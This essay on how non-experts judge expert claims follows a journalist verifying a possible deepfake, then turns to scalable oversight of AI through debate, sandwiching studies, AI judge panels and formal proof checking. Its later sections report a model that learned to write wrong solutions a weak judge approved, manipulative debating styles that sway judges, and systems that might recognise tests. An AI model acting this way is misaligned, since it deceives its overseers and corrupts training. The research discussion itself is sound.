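Reporters who cannot judge an analysis still have to decide which experts to call. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) turns Goldman's five sources of evidence and Anderson's criteria into rules of thumb for reporters. Time wrote the paper as a fellow at the Reuters Institute in Oxford. It is about expertise in general, not fake media, so some of its advice suits authenticity verdicts better than the rest.

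The most useful suggestion is that reporters build a "shadow board" of specialists for every subject they cover and choose its members systematically. It comes from Zvi Reich, a journalism scholar whom Time interviewed. An editor who does this before an election has time to look up an examiner's test results, clients and past mistakes, which Nadia doesn't have time to do by the evening.

Kai Kupferschmidt, who covers infectious diseases for *Science*, talks to experts until he stops hearing anything new, and asks them about one another's claims. This works well in virology, where he can call ten leading researchers. Nadia will run out of examiners much sooner, but she can adapt the method by asking a general question. Perhaps two people have studied her clip, but many more can say whether a messaging app's compression would destroy the trace that one of the two relied on. They can answer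 without seeing the clip, and they have less reason to care who wins the election.

Consensus is a weaker guide for a single clip, but Time also reports three conditions that the philosopher Boaz Miller thinks can show that a consensus reflects knowledge: the experts share standards of evidence, rely on varied kinds of evidence, and come from different social backgrounds. Varied evidence is the most helpful condition for authenticity verdicts, and an examiner and a witness satisfy it better than two examiners do.

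*Time* also discusses the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting and suggests that newsrooms record how often their experts turn out to be right. A newsroom could keep a similar log of authenticity verdicts. It would grow slowly because later events settle only some cases, but even a short log might show that an examiner has never admitted to being unsure.

Reich has become less hopeful about such rules and told Time that they work only "arbitrarily". The political philosopher Alfred Moore told him that there are "no shortcuts", because a reporter has to make some judgement about the quality of the evidence when she decides whom to quote. This is close to Levy's objection. The rules help Nadia more in avoiding a bad examiner than in choosing between two good ones.

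### Recordings as a backstop for testimony

Nadia's readers know less than she does, because they have not spoken to the uploader or heard the examiners hesitate. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers* calls the trust that non-experts place in experts' information "external trust", and argues that it depends on intermediaries such as journalists. It also describes a circle in checking for misinformation. To know that a flagged item is false, you need to know that the checking process is reliable, which in turn requires knowing which items are false. Tests on files of known origin offer a way out. For everything else, the paper favors many human intermediaries who challenge one another, rather than a single authority. A rival newspaper that would gladly expose any mistake Nadia made therefore gives readers some protection, provided that it does its own checking.

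In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), the philosopher Regina Rini argues that recordings have protected readers in a similar way, by supporting our practice of believing what people tell us. She thinks they do this partly by correcting false testimony. If a witness says that the candidate took the cash and he denies it, a recording can show who is wrong. Recordings also have an effect that Rini calls passive regulation, in which people are more careful to tell the truth because they know that a recording might exist, even when nobody has filmed anything.

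Deepfakes threaten both. The candidate can dismiss a real recording, and a lying witness can produce a false one. If people expect nobody to believe recordings, they also have less reason to speak carefully, which could make ordinary testimony less reliable even in disputes that involve no fake.

Rini's argument is strongest if recordings used to be convincing on their own. Habgood-Coote's work on the social norms around recordings suggests that they often weren't, and that people relied on whoever had made and published them. If so, a newspaper that can explain where a clip came from may preserve much of the backstop. But forgers can also attack people's trust in the source. Between December 2023 and December 2025, Reporters Without Borders identified at least 100 journalists in 27 countries who had been targeted by deepfakes, according to its *Responding to Deepfakes (3/3)*. A reader who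 sees a familiar reporter vouch for a video should check that the reporter's own outlet has published it.

### The liar's dividend

The candidate in Nadia's clip will probably say that AI made it. He may benefit from what the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. As people learn about deepfakes, real evidence becomes easier to dismiss as fake. In one of WITNESS's cases, a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana called a video of his own public speech a deepfake. The Force's experts confirmed that the video was authentic but struggled to produce evidence of this, because it is harder to show that nobody manipulated a file than to point to a manipulation.

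In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether such denials work. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real scandals involving politicians and then read an invented response. Some responses said that people can no longer tell what is true, while others rallied supporters by blaming the politician's opponents. Both kinds of false denial increased support for the politician, including among people from other parties, and they worked better than an apology or silence.

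The denials worked against written reports of a scandal but were largely ineffective against video, an encouraging sign that recordings can still act as Rini's backstop. But Schiff and colleagues ran the experiments before convincing AI video was widely available, so viewers may now find denials of video more believable. Wojciak and anlen think false claims that real content is AI-made are increasing even faster than AI manipulation, though they give no figures.

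A reader should give a denial some weight at first and less as denials become routine. Suppose everyone shown taking a bribe in a fake clip calls it fake, and so do half the people in genuine clips. A denial is then twice as likely if the clip is fake, so it raises the chance that the clip is fake from 10% to 18%. If 95% of the people in genuine clips call them fake, a denial raises that chance only to about 10.5%. If readers keep giving denials their old weight, guilty people benefit from calling genuine clips fake, which is known as the liar's dividend. A denial that includes something checkable, such as proof that the person was in another city, deserves more attention.

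Teaching people about deepfakes could encourage them to doubt everything. In some earlier experiments, people who had read tips about AI images became less accurate on real ones. But in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) gave 1,200 Americans either no lesson or one of five short ones, which included written tips, illustrated examples and practice with feedback. The lessons improved recognition of deepfake images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real images. Newspapers might do even better to teach readers how to find a clip's source, because that does not depend on visible faults.

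### What readers infer from a missing label

When a social network labels some posts as fake, readers may assume that somebody has checked the others. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested this with news headlines. In their first study, with 5,271 participants, warnings on some false headlines made people slightly less likely to believe those headlines but more likely to believe false headlines without a warning.

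A second study asked 1,568 participants which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines had warnings, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When some false headlines had warnings, they would consider sharing 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the false ones without a warning. This increase for false headlines without a warning disappeared, and even reversed slightly, when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. Participants could then tell that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines.

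Readers can be right to trust a post more because it has no label. If 20% of posts are fake and checkers label half of the fakes, an unlabelled post has an 11% chance of being fake, so a little more trust is justified. If checkers label only one fake in a hundred, the chance is still 19.8%. Readers go wrong when they overestimate how much is checked. The experiments used headlines, not videos, but the same problem could arise with AI labels, especially while many fakes are unlabelled. A platform could reduce the problem by labelling unchecked posts as unchecked, and a newspaper that publishes ten reader videos after examining only two should say so.

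### Wording an uncertain verdict

By evening, two examiners have told Nadia they found no sign of manipulation, but the uploader never sent the original file. She has several ways to report this.

| Wording | How readers may misunderstand it | When a newsroom can justify it |
|---|---|---|
| "The video is authentic" | The caption must be true as well | Strong evidence about the source, place and time supports the forensic result |
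| "Very likely authentic" | The chance could be anything from 60% to 99% | The examiners weighed several kinds of evidence and explain what they mean by "very likely" |
| "Experts found no sign of AI" | The video is genuine | The story also explains how easily the experts could have missed a fake |
| "A detector scored it 20% AI" | There is a 20% chance that AI made it | Almost never, unless someone has calibrated the tool on similar files |
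| "The analysis was inconclusive" | The experts were suspicious | The story gives the reason, such as a poor copy |
| "We could not verify the video" | The newspaper thinks it is fake | The story lists the checks that the newsroom made |

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether admitting doubt reduces readers' trust, as editors may fear. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, stating uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words instead of numbers. The experiments used statistics such as unemployment figures, and readers may react differently to an accusation of bribery.

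Words like "likely" are also vague. In UN climate reports, "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%, but Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found that readers in 24 countries tended to choose figures closer to 50%. Readers understood the reports' probability terms better when a numerical range appeared beside each term. Time similarly advises reporters to ask experts for percentages. This suits weather forecasts, but SWGDE tells examiners not to give a numerical probability without research behind it, and a figure invented to please a reporter would make a guess look precise.

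Nadia can avoid both problems by describing the evidence. She could write that two examiners, each working alone on a compressed copy, found no sign of manipulation, that the car park matches, that nobody has confirmed seeing the meeting, and that the candidate calls the clip a fake but has not said where he was. Readers can check some of this and see which missing fact would matter most. Many people will read only the headline, so it must not say "Candidate takes bribe" if the story is less certain. Nadia's editor may also decide not to publish yet, because people could copy the clip and share it without the caveats about missing evidence.

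## People judging AI answers they cannot verify

Nadia could also ask an AI system some of her questions, such as whether a messaging app's compression could hide the edges of a pasted face. She may get a fluent, detailed answer that she cannot check. AI developers have a similar problem. They improve a model partly by asking people to rate its answers and training it to produce more like the highly rated ones, which works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks the people cannot reliably judge unaided.

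This is the novice-expert problem again, with the human judge as the novice and the AI system as the supposed expert. But mistakes here can do more lasting damage than a juror's misplaced trust in a bad examiner, which gets one case wrong, because a rater who approves a bad answer helps train the model to give more like it.

### Testing novices on questions that specialists can grade

Researchers can measure how well an oversight method works only if somebody knows the right answers. They therefore use a design called sandwiching, in which the AI is more capable than the novices but less capable than specialists. The novices answer questions with the AI's help, and the researchers compare the results with the specialists' answers. In an early study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an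 unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either they or the assistant did alone.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those data and found a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Many may have answered the questions they knew and copied the AI on the rest. Someone who knows the answers to 30% of the questions and copies an AI that is right about 70% of the rest scores 79% without noticing any of its mistakes. This strategy stops helping once the AI knows everything the person knows.

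Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer themselves, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always right. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, of which the AI answered exactly three correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time unaided and 71% after chatting with the AI, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answers.

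People were no more accurate than the AI even when they had more time to check its answers. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes after reading the AI's answer. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, which the AI had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while the AI was again right 75% of the time. Research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

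These experiments used models from 2023. Current models make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to spot. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Engels and colleagues, who tested oversight in four games and found that every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. Sandwiching also cannot cover questions that no specialist can answer, which are the ones where people will most need oversight.

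### The theory of AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that developers train AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
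4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each system learns to win.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person who asks two AI systems where to go on holiday and judges their answers. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. The first system then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to hear every argument about every destination, because if both systems argue well, the line of argument they choose is evidence of how the others would have ended.

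The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best way to win is to be honest. Irving and colleagues think experiments have to establish this claim for each setting.

They also give a mathematical example in which the claim does hold. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. The judge cannot count them all. Bob disputes the total, so Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

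A judge who can do only quick checks could in principle settle any problem in PSPACE by watching a perfectly played debate. PSPACE is complexity theory's name for the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent to point out errors, the same judge could confirm only answers that come with a short proof.

A judge in this position does not need what Goldman calls indirect justification, because the debate has reduced an esoteric dispute to a statement the judge can check directly. Most disputes will not reduce to such a statement. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the debaters never reveal the coin. Nadia would likewise learn little from two AI systems arguing about whether her clip is genuine unless one of them pointed to something she could check.

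Another problem with the original theory was that the honest side might need an exponential amount of computation to defend a true answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which a manageable amount is enough, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more.

### When debate beat a single adviser

Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The researchers normally choose the adviser's answer at random, so it is wrong half the time.

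*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study, asked people about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. The AI debaters had the full text, and a tool marked their quotations as verified if they matched the story.

Later studies tested people on subjects they already had opinions about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on Covid-19 and 34 sceptics. These participants judged factual claims in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser, and the AI systems could cite reference sources. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as organisms built from mirror-image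 molecules. About half of its judges began with a false general belief about the subject, and its debaters had no hidden text to quote from.

The table compares these results with the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which half the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before the chat. Reading these arguments is only a brief form of debate. The adviser in that experiment was right 75% of the time.

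| What people judged | Accuracy before help | After a single adviser | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a hidden story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Covid-19 claims | 61% (adviser), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Little-known science and technology | 51% (adviser), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban | 55% | 69% | 73% |

Debate did better in every row, but much of the first result is due to the judges not seeing the text. They could only guess what happened in the story, so one verified quotation may have been enough to settle a question, and even a single adviser helped a good deal. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on verified evidence, because without it a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

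Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, separated the two effects by using weaker AI models as judges on nine tasks. When the judges could not see a text, they generally did better with debate than alone, but they did best when they read the text themselves. On tasks with no hidden text, debate helped little or not at all. In these early studies, debate therefore seems to have worked mainly by giving judges missing information, which is easier than helping them see which of two arguments is sound.

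The study by Carro and colleagues is a better test of the harder task. The debate group's 16-point gain is less impressive than it looks, because the group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and its score would probably have risen even if everyone had guessed again. The percentages also imply only about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, so the nine-point difference in their final scores could easily be chance.

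Rahman and colleagues have stronger evidence that debate beats a single adviser, though mainly for judges with mainstream views. These judges were right 71% of the time after debates and 56% after hearing one adviser. For sceptics the figures were 69% and 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Single advisers did harm by talking judges out of correct beliefs. In 140 sessions, the adviser argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and about half of those judges changed their minds.

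An adviser that is wrong half the time is easy to outperform, and real AI systems are right more often. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues let the adviser choose its own answer, the AI judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In debates, the judges were much better at rejecting the adviser's wrong choices but somewhat worse at accepting its correct ones. Recchia and colleagues also found that hearing both sides helped people when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

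This trade-off gets worse as AI improves. Suppose a debate helps a judge catch half of an AI's mistakes but also makes the judge reject 5% of its correct answers. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the judge will be right 84% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the judge will be right 93% of the time, which is worse than accepting every answer.

Debate also doesn't remove the advantage of a persuasive style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that manipulative styles of arguing moved people's verdicts about 9 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. A judge's confidence partly indicates whether the verdict is correct. In Carro and colleagues' study, people were right 61% of the time after a debate, but 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. Only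 about a quarter of the judgments were that confident.

### Panels of AI judges

People cannot read every answer an AI system gives during training, so developers often use other AI models as judges. A panel of judges should be better than one if the judges make different mistakes. If seven judges are each right 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 93% of the time. If the seven are copies that always give the same answer, like the followers of Goldman's guru, the majority is right only 75% of the time.

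Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. They found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, and that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. An AI judge may therefore be least likely to notice the mistakes it would make itself.

Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges on the same debates they showed to people. They told some judges in each panel to hold a false general belief, which kept accuracy near 50%. The judges then discussed the debate. Discussion among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 changed accuracy from 51% to 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. In panels that mixed models from different companies, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

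Copies of the same model tended to go along with the majority. When a judge with the right answer was in the minority, it gave up that answer 17% of the time, while a minority judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 9% of the time. In the mixed panels, these rates were 11% and 28%. Mixing models seems to help, but the models in the mixed panels also differed in ability, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

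Debate also affected single AI judges differently. When the researchers gave the judges no false beliefs, watching a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Someone who hears that "an AI judge approved the answer" needs to know which judge it was and how accurate it was on similar questions.

### A proof that nobody has to read

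Sometimes an AI system can supply a certificate, something a simple procedure can check without anyone judging the system's skill or honesty. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a function closely connected to the prime numbers equals zero. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that people announce proofs of it every year and almost all are wrong, so a novice had good reason to be sceptical at first.

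Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines long. Someone who read one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish it. But he wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A relatively small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on how persuasive the author is.

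According to Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics certified the proof as correct the next day. Anyone who accepts it still has to trust several things:

- **The formal statement.** The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that the statement means what people think it means. If someone carelessly defined "prime" as "odd", Lean would accept an easy proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is a famous unsolved problem. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already examined the formal statement, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described 16 months earlier. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.
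- **The assumptions.** A Lean proof can include extra axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked for these and found only Lean's three standard ones.
- **The checking programs.** The kernel could contain a bug. Several other checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. They are unlikely to share the same bug, so their agreement is strong evidence.
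- **The people who report the checks.** A novice who cannot use Lean has to take their word. Dozens of people reported that the files compiled without errors, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the process. Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI had found the proof, but he published his scripts so that others could run them without it.

Novices therefore still rely on experts, but for much smaller tasks. Specialists had to examine a short statement and some checking software instead of 17 million lines. Many did so separately, and their agreement is about as good as expert agreement gets.

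A certificate also does not explain why a result is true, so mathematicians could know that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they understood the proof. Rubinstein began writing a guide for mathematicians with help from three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove in ordinary mathematical terms.

Most questions allow no such certificate. A theorem follows from axioms and definitions, whereas the authenticity of Nadia's clip depends on what happened in a car park. A Lean proof could show that the clip must be genuine if certain premises are true, such as that a pasted face always leaves traces that survive compression, but somebody would still have to establish those premises by testing real files. Readers can partly check some other answers. If an AI system quotes a document, a reader can look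 up the quotation but may not be able to tell whether the system left out something important.

### How AI systems differ from human experts

In some ways an AI system is easier to assess than a human expert. Testers can test the exact version people use on thousands of questions with known answers in a day, while the Houston laboratory took several years to complete about 900 blind cases. An examiner with no errors in 900 representative cases could still have a true error rate of about 1 in 300. By the same rule of thumb, an AI system with no errors in 10,000 could still have a true error rate of about 1 in 3,300. But the test questions must resemble the ones people will ask, and if the system can recognise a test, its record has the same weakness as that of an examiner who knows she is being tested.

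People can also ask an AI system the same question many times without it remembering its earlier answers, whereas a human examiner can't forget her first verdict. Recchia and colleagues studied 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer although the AI's original answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the AI simply gave the right answer this time. In 40, participants noticed that it contradicted itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

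These conversations suggest that Lange is too pessimistic, at least about chatbots of that generation, when he says that AI systems lack the signs of failure that human experts show. But Recchia and colleagues expect this method to fail against a model that is consistently wrong or skilfully deceptive. If a model repeats a wrong answer ten times, a novice who counts the repetitions as ten separate opinions will be more misled than one who asked once.

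An AI system may also have learned to convince its judge, because training rewards whatever the judge approves. A human expert may slant her testimony to please a client, but she rarely gets feedback on thousands of attempts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as its only judge. They knew the correct answers but did not use them in training. The model's accuracy peaked at about 73% and then began to fall, but the judge's approval kept rising because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

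They then trained the model to criticise solutions as well as write them, so that the judge read an opposing argument before deciding. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy reached about 75% and stayed near that level. Training with the correct answers instead of a judge gave about 77%. This is good evidence that an opponent can protect a weak judge, but the method needed a limit on the length of criticisms. In early runs without one, the critic won almost every time by writing longer criticisms, whether or not the solution was wrong. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a real mistake.

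Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose that trust in AI as a source of knowledge should rest on demonstrated competence, falsifiability and intellectually responsible behaviour. Falsifiability is hardest to secure for answers that nobody can ever check. If an AI system advises a city to build a tram line instead of a bus network, the city will learn how the tram performs but not how the buses would have done. Non-experts can check the eclipse prediction in Goldman's example on the predicted date, but they may never be able to check advice like this.

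The city must then judge the system's advice by its record on questions that people could check. People judge human experts the same way, which is reasonable when the same skill produces the answers they can check and the ones they can't. An AI system may be less likely to use the same skill for both. Developers can train it on mathematics and programming using known answers or automatic tests, but for advice about trams they may have only the approval of human or AI judges. The system could therefore learn to give persuasive advice about trams without being good at it, even if it excels at questions people can check.
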